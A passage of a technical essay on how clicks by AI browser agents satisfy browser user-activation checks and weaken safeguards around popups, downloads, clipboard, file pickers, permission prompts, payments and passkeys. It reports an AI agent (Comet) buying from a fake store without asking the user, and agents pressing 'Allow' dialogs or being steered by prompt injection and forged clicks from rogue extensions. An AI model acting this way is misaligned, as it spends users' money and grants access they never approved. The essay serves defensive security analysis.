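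Manifold reported both problems on May 21, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic then closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other report, saying that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. According to The Hacker News, the internal report meant to cover the fix had been marked as resolved before June 9. But on July 7 Manifold examined version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had reported, and found the relevant code unchanged. As of July 14 there was no patch, and Anthropic had not responded publicly.

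It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw since then. Its August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, does not mention the flaw. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) describes ClaudeBleed as closed but does not discuss the forged click. Manifold found that the forged click still worked after Anthropic had restricted the ClaudeBleed route.

The changes announced in August affect what a forged click might achieve. The agent now approves actions itself when it determines that they are safe, unless the user switches this off, and a classifier blocks actions that do not match the user's original request. If the forged click still works, the approval box may no longer block the resulting actions by default. The classifier might not help much either, because it compares each action with the request, which is forged in this attack.

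### What checking isTrusted would stop

The researchers proposed adding one line of code to reject any click with isTrusted = false, which would have stopped the attack they demonstrated. A rogue extension could forge the click but could not edit the handler that rejects it, because browsers run an extension's content script separately from the page's scripts and from other extensions.

A check inside the page would be weaker, because an extension with access to the page can interfere with the page's code. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a related failure in another Claude feature, whose approval prompts appeared in a web page. A script from the researchers' extension pressed any "Allow" button it found, once a second. Two months earlier, Borah had made the general point that an approval gate is a logging feature rather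 than a control if a program can satisfy it.

The extra line would protect only the one button. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a way for one extension to take control of five AI products, including Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that the extension put its own code into the web page from which each product accepted commands, and sent commands from there. That attack does not need a forged click, so there is no isTrusted value to check. An extension with Chrome's debugger permission could pass the check by sending a click that the browser marks as trusted.

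The check also has no effect on browser agents. Suppose a person asks an agent to change a setting on claude.ai, and text hidden in a message there leads the agent to press the button for the Gmail task. The agent sends its click through the browser, which marks the event as trusted. The repaired handler accepts it as it would the person's own click, although the person never asked anyone to read their mail.

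One of the nine tasks could turn an untrusted click into trusted ones. TechRadar reports that the task has Claude find promotional messages in the user's inbox and click their unsubscribe links. The forged click that starts the task carries isTrusted = false, so a handler can still identify it as scripted. But if Claude then sends its own clicks through the browser's input handling, every page it unsubscribes from receives a trusted event, and nothing in that event shows that another extension started the task.

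## Popups, downloads, clipboard and files

Browsers require little or nothing beyond a recent click to allow popups, downloads, clipboard access and file pickers. A page that receives an agent's click can therefore use these features much as if a person had clicked. Scripts can also read the activation record, so the page can wait for a click before acting. An example in MDN's *UserActivation* checks for transient activation before requesting media playback. A hostile page could run the same check several times a second and open a popup as soon as the agent clicked anywhere.

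### Popups

Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari block window.open() by default unless the page has transient activation. People can exempt a site in the browser's settings, which lets it open windows without a click.

An agent's click on "Pay now" opens the payment company's window, as a person's click would. It can also open an advertisement. A person has to look at the advertisement, work out where it came from and close it, while an agent loses a step or two and may leave a few unwanted tabs open for its owner to find.

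The new window might contain a prompt injection, but this adds little to the attacker's options, because a script that can call window.open() can usually write on the page the agent is already reading. The popup blocker matters more when the window is one part of a larger attack, such as the one in which holding down Enter pressed a button on a second site.

### Downloads

Browsers differ more over downloads. In Chrome, a page can start one download without a click. If it tries to start another before anyone interacts with the page again, Chrome asks whether the site may download multiple files. Safari asks the first time a site tries to download something and remembers the answer. Firefox normally saves the file without asking.

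Chrome's download limit stops a page from filling someone's disk while they read, but it probably does little against a page that an agent is using. Chromium counts the agent's click as a user interaction, so an agent working through a ten-page form should give the site a new download allowance with each click.

For some file types that can run code, Chrome also omits its usual download warning if a user gesture started the download and the person had visited the site on an earlier day. The reasoning is that the file is probably harmless if the person knows the site and meant to download it. An agent's click can meet the gesture condition even if nobody meant to download anything.

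A page can apply a stricter rule to an embedded frame by putting it in a sandbox, which restricts what the frame may do. The browser then blocks the frame's downloads unless the page has expressly allowed them. A click does not lift this restriction, so it works equally well whether a person or an agent clicks. But it protects only sites that use it. An agent that clicks on an advertisement in an ordinary frame activates the frame, as any other visitor would.

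A downloaded file does nothing until something opens it. The person might open it days later, believing it is the invoice they asked the agent to fetch. An agent that can also run programs on the computer might open it immediately.

### The clipboard

The clipboard holds whatever the user last copied. Firefox and Safari require transient activation before a page can read from it or write to it.

Chrome has looser rules for writing to the clipboard. Its older copy command needs a click, but the newer clipboard functions generally let the page in the active tab write without one. An agent's click therefore adds little to a page's ability to write to the clipboard in Chrome.

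A page that writes to the clipboard can do harm when somebody pastes. It can replace a copied bank account number with the attacker's, or copy a harmful command and tell the visitor to paste it into the computer's command window, supposedly to fix an error or prove that they are human. A person may find that request odd, but an agent that controls the whole desktop could follow the instructions itself. The page would need only one click from the agent to fill the clipboard.

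Reading the clipboard is more dangerous than writing to it because people copy passwords and login codes. If the copied text came from another site, Firefox and Safari show a small "Paste" button after the click, and the page can't read the text until someone presses it. The browser draws this button, so page scripts can't press it. An agent whose clicks go only to the page can't either, but an agent that clicks through the operating system can.

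Chrome asks for permission the first time a site tries to read the clipboard. If the person agrees, the site can read it on later visits without a click. When an agent opens the page, the site can then read a password that the person has just copied in another program.

Chrome requires the page to have focus, meaning that it is the page receiving keyboard input. When a person is browsing, the focused page is usually the one in front of them. However, Chromium (2025) sets focus on a page when its tab comes under the agent's control, even if the person is looking at another tab. A background page might therefore pass this check during an agent's task.

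### File pickers

A file picker is the dialog in which someone chooses a file from their computer. Pages can open one in two ways, both of which need transient activation. The older upload button gives the page the contents of the chosen file. The File System Access functions, which Chrome and Edge support, give the page a handle, a lasting reference that lets it read the file again later and, with permission, change it.

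Opening a picker does not give the page any files, because someone still has to choose one. That choice protects the person only if they know which site is asking. ndevtk, in *Writeups*, described a way to mislead them with a few lines of script:

1. The person presses and releases the mouse button on the attacker's page.
2. The page calls showOpenFilePicker(), which checks for transient activation but leaves it in place.
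3. The page then uses the same activation to open google.com in a new tab.
4. The picker appears over Google's page, but the handle to the chosen file goes to the attacker.

Chromium fixed this by making the File System Access functions consume user activation. The picker now uses up the click in step 2, so the browser blocks the new tab in step 3.

The fix works the same way for an agent's click, but the person may be confused even without the second tab, because they may be reading something else when the picker appears and didn't click anything to open it.

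Some agents can choose which file to upload, and a prompt injection could influence that choice. A desktop agent can use the file picker because it controls the whole screen. A program that drives Chrome through the debugging protocol doesn't need the picker, since one of the protocol's commands attaches a file directly to an upload button.

### Which checks lose most

How much an agent's click weakens a check depends on how harmful the abuse is and whether anything besides the click requirement prevents it.

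| Feature | Possible harm | What remains after the agent's click | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popup | Wasted attention | Nothing | Little |
| Download | A harmful or misleading file | File scanning; someone has to open the file | Some, or much if the agent can open files |
| Clipboard writing | Altered text or a harmful command | Someone has to paste it | Some in Firefox and Safari, little in Chrome |
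| Clipboard reading | Leaked passwords and codes | A "Paste" button or an earlier permission | Much if the agent can press the button |
| File picker | Leaked or overwritten files | Choosing the file | Much if the agent can choose it |

The popup blocker fails most completely, since nothing else stops the window from opening, but it matters least, because an agent is hardly annoyed.

Reading the clipboard and opening files could do far more damage, and for both, browser makers required the user to respond to the browser's own buttons or dialogs as well as click in the page. This second step still works as a check when an agent can click only inside the page. It fails when the agent can also control those buttons and dialogs, because the same program then supplies both the click and the response.

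Downloads fall in between. The click was never a strong barrier, since Chrome allows one download without it. But it does affect Chrome's warnings, and a person doesn't have to choose anything after the click. I expect this to matter most for agents that can also run programs, since they could open a harmful file within seconds of downloading it.

### Chrome's rules for its own agent

When Gemini in Chrome is acting, Chrome records which tabs belong to the agent's task and treats several of these features differently in those tabs.

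**New tabs.** Chromium (2025) has one test where the agent clicks a link that would normally open a new tab, and another where a script tries to open one after the agent's click. Both pass only if the new address loads in the agent's current tab instead, so the click evidently gets past the popup blocker.

The reason given in a comment beside the tests is that the code coordinating the agent "does not yet handle multi-tab cases"; the comment does not mention security. In code from November 2025, Chromium also keeps new pages in the same tab when a person clicks while the task is paused, because the person may be acting on the agent's behalf and the agent will still be tied to that tab when it resumes.

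As a result, if "Pay now" normally opens the payment company's page in a new window, that page replaces the shop's page instead, and any data held in the shop's page may be lost. An advertisement that would have sat unread in another tab also replaces the page the agent was using, so the agent is more likely to read it.

An exception in the execution engine, the code that runs the agent's actions, lets a task's tabs open a separate window while an action that needs one is in progress (Chromium, 2025). The exception may be for signing in through another company's account, which often uses a separate window and is handled in the same file.

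**Links to other programs.** Some links open a program outside the browser. A mailto: link, for example, starts the user's email program. When Chrome's agent clicks one in Chromium's test, the browser blocks it and reports an error to the agent.

In another test, the agent clicks an ordinary link, and a frame on the next page tries to open the outside program. Chrome reports that the click succeeded but still blocks the program. According to a comment, the test uses this indirect route because the agent would finish its task on a more direct one before Chrome checked whether a task was running. This suggests that a page might get around the block by waiting for the task to end, although Chrome would then apply its ordinary rules for opening outside programs.

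Chrome blocks the File System Access picker during an agent's task. A test has the agent click a "save" button, once with the block on and once with it off. A stand-in for the file dialog chooses a file automatically, and the test then checks for the icon Chrome displays when a page has access to a file.

The icon appears only when the block is off. In that case, the agent's click was enough to open the picker, and the page could then change the file because saving a file implicitly grants permission to write to it. With the block on, the page can save the file normally once the test removes the agent's task.

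The block is on by default, according to the settings list in Chromium (2025). That list has no equivalent for ordinary upload buttons or the clipboard, though Chrome may handle them elsewhere.

**Downloads.** Chrome lets its agent download files. If the agent's click would open a dialog asking where to save a file, the execution engine delays the dialog and cancels the agent's remaining actions. If the task is then paused, the person gets control of the tab and the dialog opens. The agent cannot act during the pause, so the person chooses where to save the file. If the task ends instead, Chromium cancels the dialog.

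This mainly protects people who have set Chrome to ask where to save each file. The test has to turn that setting on before it can check the rule. With Chrome's usual settings, there is often no dialog to hold back, and the file goes straight to the downloads folder.

The same test shows that Chrome can identify the agent's downloads. The page starts one download by script before the agent acts and another when the agent clicks. Chrome's usage statistics record only the second as the agent's.

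**Navigation.** An agent can also open an address without clicking a link. Chrome has an option to do this without a user gesture, so that the browser does not treat the navigation as the person's action. The option is on by default but normally has no effect, because it applies only to an older method of navigation and Chrome now uses a newer one unless someone switches that off. A November 2025 copy of the navigation tool from Chromium (2025) did not have the option.

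Chromium describes both the option and the newer method as fixes for the same bug, which it identifies only by number. The bug may not have been a security problem. In the November 2025 browser code, a navigation with a user gesture also makes the browser show the window, which would be a nuisance if the agent were working in a window the person had put aside.

Chrome stops the agent from following links to certain file types, such as JSON files. It also has a rule that skips the "Leave site?" dialog during an agent's task, but that rule is off by default.

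These tests date from June 2026 at the latest. In July, peter.sh's list of Chromium settings still showed the File System Access block as on by default. Chromium's task code from that month could still hold a download dialog for the person, and a comment in the code still described the agent as acting on only one tab. In August, the execution engine and its test file were still in the same directory in Chromium, though their contents may have changed.

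### Rules that follow the task

Chrome identifies the agent by checking whether the tab belongs to an agent's task and, for some rules, whether the agent currently has control, rather than by examining each click.

Chrome has a list of sites that its agent may not visit. One of Chromium's tests pauses the agent's task, as if the person had taken over, and then has a script call click() on a link to a blocked site. The page opens, even though nobody clicked the link, because Chrome applies the person's rules when the agent no longer has control.

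This works because Chrome controls who can use the tab. While the agent waits for the person to answer a question, for instance, the person can reply but cannot interact with the task's tabs, so a click that reaches the page during that time did not come from the person's mouse.

Chrome also uses the same information for purposes other than security. On a Mac, the operating system normally draws a page's dropdown menus, so they do not appear in the images of the page that Chrome captures for the agent. Chrome therefore draws the menus itself while the agent has control, and switches back when the person takes over.

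Browser makers could therefore apply different rules to their own agents without changing what isTrusted means or asking websites to detect AI. For example, Chrome could stop a page from reading the clipboard until the person took over from the agent, as it does with the download dialog. The page would still receive a trusted event when the agent clicked, but that event would no longer be enough for Chrome to allow the read.

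Chrome's rules depend on its own record of agent tasks, so an outside agent such as Browser Use would not trigger them. If the agent uses the debugging protocol, Chrome can at least detect the connection. If a desktop agent clicks through the operating system, Chrome has no record of a task and applies the rules it would apply to a person.

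## Permission prompts, payment sheets and proof of a person

Some features need a second decision after the click. When a video-call site requests access to the camera, the browser opens its own dialog to ask for permission. Browsers do the same for the microphone, location and notifications, and some payments use a payment sheet drawn by the browser. An agent's click can open most of these dialogs, but whether the agent can also answer them depends on where it can click.

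### Input and agreement

User activation records that input reached a page, while a granted permission records that the user agreed to let a particular site use a particular feature. W3C's *Permissions* (2025), the draft standard for these decisions, calls a feature powerful if the user must give "express permission" before a site can use it. Each permission is in one of three states: granted, denied or prompt, which means the user has not decided yet.

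When a site requests a powerful feature, the browser follows roughly these steps:

1. It looks up the state for that feature and that site's origin.
2. If the state is granted or denied, it returns that answer without asking anything.
3. If the state is prompt, it asks the user.
4. It stores the answer for next time.

None of these steps checks for user activation. A feature that needs both has to require activation separately.

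| | User activation | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Qualifying input reached a window | The user agreed to a named feature |
| What it belongs to | A window | Usually an origin |
| How long it lasts | Seconds, or as long as the page for sticky activation | From a single visit to indefinitely |
| Whether an agent's click in the page creates it | Yes | No, someone still has to answer the dialog |

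W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) advises designers to require user activation for several kinds of function, including those that bring up a permission prompt. On this view, a click allows a page to ask for permission, and the page can use the feature once the user agrees. The document adds that activation is often necessary but "not always sufficient" to protect people from invasive behaviour.

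User activation and express permission are easy to confuse because W3C groups used the word "powerful" for features requiring either one. In the June 2024 discussion, Appelquist asked whether the permissions draft and the design principles could share one definition, and whether the principles should recommend express permission as well as activation. Yasskin (2024) favoured a single definition. According to Yasskin, the permissions draft had once used "powerful feature" for anything that some code might not be allowed to access, for any reason. A later edit narrowed the term to features that need the user's permission, and Yasskin could find no linked review of that change. The published versions still differ, as the 2025 permissions draft requires express permission, while the 2026 principles on powerful functions recommend activation and treat consent in a separate chapter.

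*Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features*, a Chromium policy written by dominickn, sets an encrypted connection as the minimum for new features. Ideally, a feature should also require a user gesture and a page that is not inside a frame. The user must then consent directly, through a prompt or a chooser such as the file picker, while the site is open in a foreground tab. Chromium's developers considered treating frequent visits as a sign of trust but rejected the idea because there was no real evidence that people who use a site often also want to give it their location or files.

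A person's answer to a prompt is also imperfect evidence of what they want. The design principles warn that people often lack the context to answer well, and that frequent questions lead to habitual responses. They recommend asking only in exceptional cases. Somebody who presses "Allow" just to get rid of a dialog has still given express permission as the standard defines it.

The permissions draft also lets software decide. It describes a granted permission as one given by "the user, or the user agent on the user's behalf", where "user agent" is W3C's term for a browser. Browsers already use this freedom to deny nuisance requests automatically. Read literally, the wording would also cover a browser whose built-in AI agent pressed "Allow".

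### Permissions the agent inherits

An agent doesn't have to answer a prompt if the person answered it months ago. Suppose someone allowed a video-call site to use their camera on every visit. When an agent later opens the site in the same browser profile, the browser finds the state "granted" at step 2 and shows no dialog. The person did give permission, but they gave it when they were the one in front of the camera.

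Browsers limit this by letting permissions lapse. Some prompts offer access for the current visit only, and browsers may withdraw permissions from sites that a person has stopped visiting. An agent could prevent that withdrawal if the browser counts the agent's visits as the person's.

The stored permission also belongs to the whole origin, so advertising scripts that a site loads directly into its page can use it. In February 2026, Chrome Platform Status announced an intervention based on the view that people consent to the site, not necessarily to every third-party script on it. It covers the camera, microphone, location, clipboard and several kinds of connected device. The intervention would help whether a person or an agent was using the page, because it depends on which script makes the request.

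### When a site may ask about notifications

Notifications are the clearest case of a prompt that itself needs a click. So many sites used to ask for permission as soon as they opened that Safari and Firefox now require user input before showing the full prompt. Chrome generally does not.

In WebKit, Safari's engine, a page that doesn't yet have push permission uses up its transient activation when it tries to subscribe and the permission prompt appears. WebKit added tests for this, and a reviewer asked whether Chrome and Firefox also skipped the activation check once the user had allowed or denied permission.

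Firefox's developers hesitated to require a gesture before a site could ask to send notifications, because the rule would affect nearly every site that asked. In Mozilla's *Require user gestures for push notifications*, a developer reported that less than 1% of sites seen by Firefox's beta version made the request after a gesture. Firefox adopted the rule in version 72, in January 2020, but if a site asks before a gesture, Firefox still shows a small icon in the address bar, and the person can open the prompt from there.

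Chrome has mostly tried methods other than requiring user activation. It hides requests from sites it considers abusive, and Google's *Lighter notification prompts on Android* describes a prompt that doesn't block the page and disappears if nobody answers. Venkat (2026), in *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups*, found an experimental setting, off by default, that would silence requests until the user clicked, tapped or typed. In August, Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026), in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*, credited Chrome's measures with removing over 7 billion notifications a day on Android. They list measures such as withdrawing permissions and limiting how many messages a site may send, but no activation requirement.

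Safari and Firefox let a site ask to send notifications only after a user gesture, and an agent's click counts as one. A site can wait for the agent's first click and then ask, so the person may return to find the request on top of a page they have never read. They can still refuse, so this does little harm. The click was a poor filter even when people made it. Google's *An origin trial for a new HTML &lt;permission&gt; element* points out that a browser cannot tell whether someone pressed a "Locate me" button or clicked at random because the page was slow. W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024), the notes of a meeting between browser developers, says the gesture requirement "isn't much of a filter".

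### Permission from a click on a trusted control

A click would be better evidence if the browser could identify the button's purpose. Roesner and colleagues (2012) developed this idea in *User-Driven Access Control*. They objected that prompts interrupt people and that permissions granted at installation give programs more access than they need. They proposed instead deriving permission from something the person was going to do anyway, such as pressing a camera button to take a photo.

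An ordinary camera button can't do this job, because the application draws it and could label it "Next". Roesner and colleagues therefore had the operating system supply the button, which they called an access control gadget. It works in this order:

1. The application reserves a place for a camera gadget in its window.
2. The system draws the gadget there and keeps the application from altering it or pressing it.
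3. The person presses it.
4. The system gives the application access to the camera, for a single photo if that is what the gadget stands for.

The system can identify the gadget that was pressed, what it means and which application contained it, so it can treat the press as permission without asking the person anything further. The design requires "authentic" user input, so a press generated by the application doesn't count.

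Google revived much of this for the web. Its developers first tested a general permission button that sites could place in their pages, with text and icons chosen by the browser. Apple and Mozilla thought a single button for all features would be too complicated, and Google switched to a separate button for each. Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) announced the location button for Chrome 144 in January. In April, Chromium's reviewers approved a camera and microphone button for Chrome 149, according to Chrome Platform Status. Jan-Ivar Bruaroey then asked whether the approved version would let sites request permission before they turned on the camera. Browser developers had agreed on the button partly by dropping that approach and asking at the point of use instead.

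*The HTML Permission Elements*, from the Web Platform Incubator Community Group, specifies that the browser ignores a press on a permission button if the event's isTrusted is false, if something covers the button, or if the button appeared or moved within the last half second. Otherwise, the browser requests the permission through the ordinary steps, and the location button then fetches the location.

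Unlike the 2012 design, Chrome normally asks the user to confirm. Chromium's *Technical README* describes a press on the button in the page, followed by a confirmation drawn by the browser. It calls the confirmation crucial because a site could otherwise trick someone into granting permission with a single click.

The trials went well by the measures Google chose. Early results presented to W3C showed that people took 25% to 30% less time to decide, and that the share who granted permission did not fall. More people chose to allow access only once. Later, Zoom reported 46.9% fewer errors when starting a camera or microphone, and the property site ZapImóveis found that 54.4% of users who had blocked location access restored it. These figures mostly measure whether people got a feature working. They are weaker evidence of how many people understood what they had allowed, and they don't cover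 what happens when software presses the button.

### What the trusted control is worth to an agent

An agent's click passes the isTrusted check on Chrome's buttons. A click on the location button is still certain to concern location, unlike a click on an ordinary button. But it is evidence that the user wants the site to know where they are only if the user made the click. An agent might have clicked because text in the page persuaded it that it had to share the location to see delivery times.

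The browser's confirmation dialog matters more when an agent presses a browser-drawn "Use location" button than when a person does, because it may be the first time anybody has asked the person. Asking again adds fairly little if the person has just pressed the button themselves.

Google's developers have considered removing that second step in some cases. The 2024 meeting notes suggest that a button could probably work without the confirmation if the permission was low-risk or the user had already granted it. Once a user has granted the location permission, each press already fetches their position without another prompt, so an agent can send the site an updated position on its own.

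The buttons can also bring back a request that the person has refused. If someone has blocked a site from using their location, a script on the site can't make the prompt reappear, but a press on the location button can. Google designed the button this way to help people who had blocked access by mistake. If an agent presses it, the person sees a request they have already refused. They can refuse again, but repeated requests are part of why people started pressing "Allow" without reading.

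Roesner and colleagues' original design would lose more, because pressing the gadget is all it takes to grant permission. The design would work only if the operating system could distinguish an agent's press from a person's and did not treat the agent's as authentic. The system could often tell them apart, because it can identify input that came from another program. Its designers would then also have to decide how to treat input from the speech software that some people use to control their computers.

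### Who can press a browser-drawn dialog

Google's developers call the upper edge of the web page the "line of death". A site can draw anything below that line, including a convincing copy of a permission prompt, but nothing above it. Pressing "Allow" on the copy grants no permission. The real prompt is part of the browser, and its buttons are not elements of the page, even when the prompt overlaps the page.

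| Who or what tries to press "Allow" | Can it? |
|---|---|
| A script in the page | No, since the button is outside anything the script can reach |
| An agent whose clicks go only to page content | No, for the same reason |
| A program that controls the browser through automation tools | It may not need to, because it can set the permission directly |
| An agent that controls the whole desktop | Usually, because to the browser its click looks like a mouse click |
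| An agent built into the browser | Only if the browser maker lets it |

The third row covers permissions set by a command, without a dialog. WebDriver and Chrome's debugging protocol both include such commands so that websites can test how their pages behave after a user allows or refuses the camera. A browser agent that uses these tools could grant itself camera access before opening the site, if its developer wrote it to do so. The AI model inside the agent could do this only if the developer gave it access to the command.

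Permission prompts fail most clearly as proof of a person when a desktop agent is in use, because it can see the browser's dialogs in its screenshots and click them. If a dialog blocks its task, pressing "Allow" is the natural next step. The agent's decisions then lead to both the site's request and the answer, without the person deciding either.

Draft European requirements for browsers address only what the page does. Under a clause edited by Whalley, the product "shall protect permission prompts against manipulation by the web page". A browser could meet that clause while a desktop agent answered every prompt, because an agent is not a web page. If the page contained text instructing the agent to press "Allow", the page would arguably have manipulated the prompt indirectly, but a browser would struggle to detect this.

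### Apple's restriction on synthetic clicks

Apple faced a version of this problem before there were AI agents, when malicious programs on a Mac generated clicks to approve the security prompts they triggered, often faster than the user could read them.

Apple responded by requiring macOS programs to get the user's permission before they can control other programs. It also made certain security prompts ignore software-generated clicks, so the user has to answer them with physical input. A browser would need something close to this to keep a desktop agent from pressing "Allow".

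The restriction was hard to get right. In 2018 and again in 2019, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that software could click prompts that were supposed to be protected. The 2019 method involved exceptions Apple had made to keep some older programs working. Apple could fix such mistakes because it controls both the prompt and how clicks reach it.

A browser is in a weaker position because macOS treats a Chrome permission prompt as part of an ordinary application's window, and a desktop agent that already has permission to control other programs can usually press it. The browser could check with the operating system where a click came from, but the result may not be reliable on every system. Refusing all software-generated clicks would also shut out people who use speech control. Apple could accept that for a few rare security prompts, but browsers show permission prompts much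 more often.

### What a payment sheet asks

Payment Request is the W3C standard that lets a shop open a payment sheet in place of its own card form. The shop's script lists the payment methods it accepts, gives the total and calls show(). The browser or a payment app then displays the sheet. The person checks the total and chooses how to pay, and a delivery address if the shop has requested one. When they approve, the shop receives the details it needs to collect the money.

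The Payment Request standard used to require transient activation for every call to show(), but it now lets each browser decide whether to refuse a call without it. The change supports payment pages that open through a redirect and so start without activation. If the page does have transient activation, show() uses it up. Chrome allows one payment sheet without activation per page load and requires activation for any further sheets. Safari's engine still lists show() among the functions that need activation.

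In either case, the standard also requires the page to be visible and allows only one payment sheet at a time. For browsers that don't require activation, it suggests ignoring clicks for a short time after the sheet opens, so that a click meant for the page doesn't land on "Pay".

Requiring a click does little to stop an agent from opening a payment sheet. In Safari, the agent's click meets the requirement, and in Chrome, the first sheet on a page doesn't need a click. The person's protection comes from the sheet, where they approve a stated amount to a stated recipient. Their approval doesn't establish that the shop is honest or that the product is the right one. If an agent has put the wrong printer ink in the basket, the sheet may still show a plausible total.

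How well a payment sheet protects against an agent depends on which software draws it and what the user must do to approve the payment. Apple Pay requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a passcode. Some payment apps in Chrome display a web page inside the sheet, and software that controls the browser may be able to operate that page like any other. If the only remaining step is to click a "Pay" button, the sheet offers much less protection than it appears to.

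### User presence and user verification

A fingerprint or a touch on a security key is better evidence that a person is present than any click on the screen. WebAuthn, the W3C standard behind passkeys, defines two levels of this evidence. An authenticator is the device or program that holds the secret key for an account, such as a phone, a laptop's security chip or a USB security key.

- **User presence** means that someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. It doesn't show who they were.
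- **User verification** means that the authenticator checked the person locally, for instance by fingerprint, face or PIN. It is meant to distinguish the authenticator's owner from other people.

The authenticator reports presence and verification in a single byte. Counting from the right, bit 0 stands for presence and bit 2 for verification, so 00000001 means presence alone and 00000101 means both. The other bits carry unrelated information. The authenticator signs this byte together with a fingerprint of the browser's data, which includes the site's origin and a random challenge the site has just issued. The site's server checks the signature.

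The browser reports isTrusted to the page, but the shop's server never receives proof of it. The server does receive the signed presence report, which nobody can produce without the secret key. An old report won't work because it contains the wrong challenge.

An agent can click "Sign in with a passkey", but it can't touch a USB key or supply a fingerprint. A PIN is weaker, since a desktop agent that knows it may be able to type it. Some password managers hold passkeys in software and accept a click in their own window as proof that the user is present, and a desktop agent could make that click too. A site that requires presence can't easily tell this click from a touch on a USB key.

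Automation tools can also create a virtual authenticator, which reports that a user is present and verified when nobody is there. Developers need this to test their login pages. It can sign only with keys that the tool has created or loaded, so it can't sign with the passkey on someone's phone. But if an agent used it to register a new passkey on an account the person was already logged into, software alone could pass the site's user verification from then on.

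A person can also prove they are present while misunderstanding what they are approving. Suppose someone is logging in to their email when their agent, working in another tab, starts a login at their bank. Their security key lights up and they touch it. The bank receives valid proof that someone was there, but the person thinks they have logged in to their email. Most security keys have no screen to show which site the login is for, although the browser's dialog normally names it.

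Secure Payment Confirmation, another W3C standard, deals with this for payments. It works through Payment Request and uses a key that the person has registered with their bank or another party to the payment. The browser displays the recipient, the amount and the card or account, then asks for user verification, such as a fingerprint. The authenticator's signature covers those payment details, so if a shop displayed one amount and charged another, the charge would not match the signed record. An agent on its own can open the dialog but can't supply the fingerprint. Signed payment instructions can also let an agent pay later, within limits the person has set.

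Even strong proof that a person is present applies only to the moment when they give it. A bank may know that its customer was present to log in at 9:00, but the session cookie doesn't show who pressed "Transfer" at 9:30.

### The form that never opens the sheet

Most of this protection is optional for the shop. A shop can collect card details in an ordinary form, or charge a card it stored after an earlier purchase. In both cases "Pay now" is a button in the page that sends an order to the shop's server. The browser handles this like any other form submission, so it doesn't open a payment sheet or require an authenticator, and no permission prompt covers spending money.

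Browsers can fill a saved card into such a form. Depending on the browser, the card and the user's settings, they may first ask for the card's security code or the device's unlock method. Banks can also require their own confirmation of an online payment, and European rules often make this mandatory, with exceptions for payments such as small or low-risk ones. The shop's form doesn't control whether the bank asks for this confirmation, but the bank sees only the payment, not how the order came about.

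In August 2025, the security company Guardio tested what an agent would do at a shop like this. Its researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart store, with product pages and a checkout. They opened the store in Perplexity's Comet browser and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. The store contained no hidden instructions, so this was an ordinary scam of the kind aimed at people, not a prompt injection. The site had visible clues that it wasn't Walmart's, including its address.

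The researchers repeated the test several times and the results varied. In some runs, as Iqbal also reports, Comet used the stored address and card to place the order in seconds without asking the user to confirm. In others it treated the store as suspicious and stopped, or left the user to finish the checkout. Guardio didn't publish the number of runs or how many ended in a purchase, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The test also covers a single product as it was in mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents would buy from the same store.

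The test does show that the browser's checks left the decision to the agent. Comet clicked ordinary buttons and entered the saved card into an ordinary form. If the store had called show(), the person might have seen an unfamiliar web address next to the price of the watch. But the people running a fake store choose its checkout, and they have no reason to use one that asks the victim to confirm the payment.

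## Clickjacking defences and what the clicker saw

A clickjacking attacker can use a real shop's checkout instead of building a fake one. The attacker makes a page with a "Play video" button, then loads the shop's payment page over it in a transparent frame, with "Pay now" exactly over "Play video". A visitor who tries to play the video sees only the attacker's page, but the browser delivers the click to the frame on top, which presses "Pay now". If the visitor is logged in to the shop, the order goes through in their name.

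The same-origin policy stops the attacker's script from pressing "Pay now" itself, which is why the attacker needs somebody else's click. That click passes both of the browser's checks. It came from a real mouse, so isTrusted is true. The press also activates both the shop's frame and the attacker's page around it. Niemietz (2017), in *UI Redressing and Trustworthy Events*, warned that the W3C's trusted events have little to do with whether an event is trustworthy, and that the name may confuse people about what the mark protects against. (UI redressing is another name for clickjacking.)

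### Visual and temporal integrity

*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) describes two conditions a click should meet before anyone treats it as deliberate. Visual integrity means the person can fully see both the target and the pointer, and temporal integrity means they have had enough time to understand what they are about to press.

The transparent frame breaks visual integrity, as does a page that covers the recipient and amount on a payment form but leaves the "Pay" button showing. A page breaks temporal integrity if it swaps one button for another after the person has decided to click. People typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so they can't stop a click they have already begun.

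In February 2012, Huang and colleagues tested three attacks on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants earned 25 cents for a task of about a minute on an unfamiliar website. The researchers assigned them randomly to 27 groups with different combinations of attack and defence, and told them afterwards that the attack was simulated. They analysed 2,064 of the 3,521 recruits, excluding people who had taken part before and, in the tests with a Facebook button, anyone they could not confirm was logged in to Facebook.

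| Attack | What the page did | People fooled without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pointer | Hid the real pointer and drew another, so that a click on "skip this ad" landed on a webcam's "Allow" button | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Double-click | Put a request for access to the person's Google account under the pointer between the two clicks | 43 of 90 (47%) |
| Fast game | Put a Facebook "Like" button under the hidden real pointer during a game that rewarded quick clicks | 83 of 84 (98%) |

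The 98% is the least informative of these results. In another group, the game openly showed the "Like" button as the next thing to press, and 83 of 84 people still pressed it. The game had trained them to click almost anything, so hiding the button did not measurably increase clicks.

The fake-pointer test has a better comparison group, in which only 4 of 68 people pressed "Allow" without the trick. The double-click result may be too low, because the Google window took more than half a second to appear for 31 of the 46 people who let the time run out without pressing the button.

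### Forbidding frames

The most widely used defence is a header, an instruction that a server sends with a page. With X-Frame-Options, or the newer frame-ancestors rule, a shop can tell browsers not to display its payment page inside other sites. The attacker's frame then stays empty, and a click on "Play video" doesn't reach the payment page.

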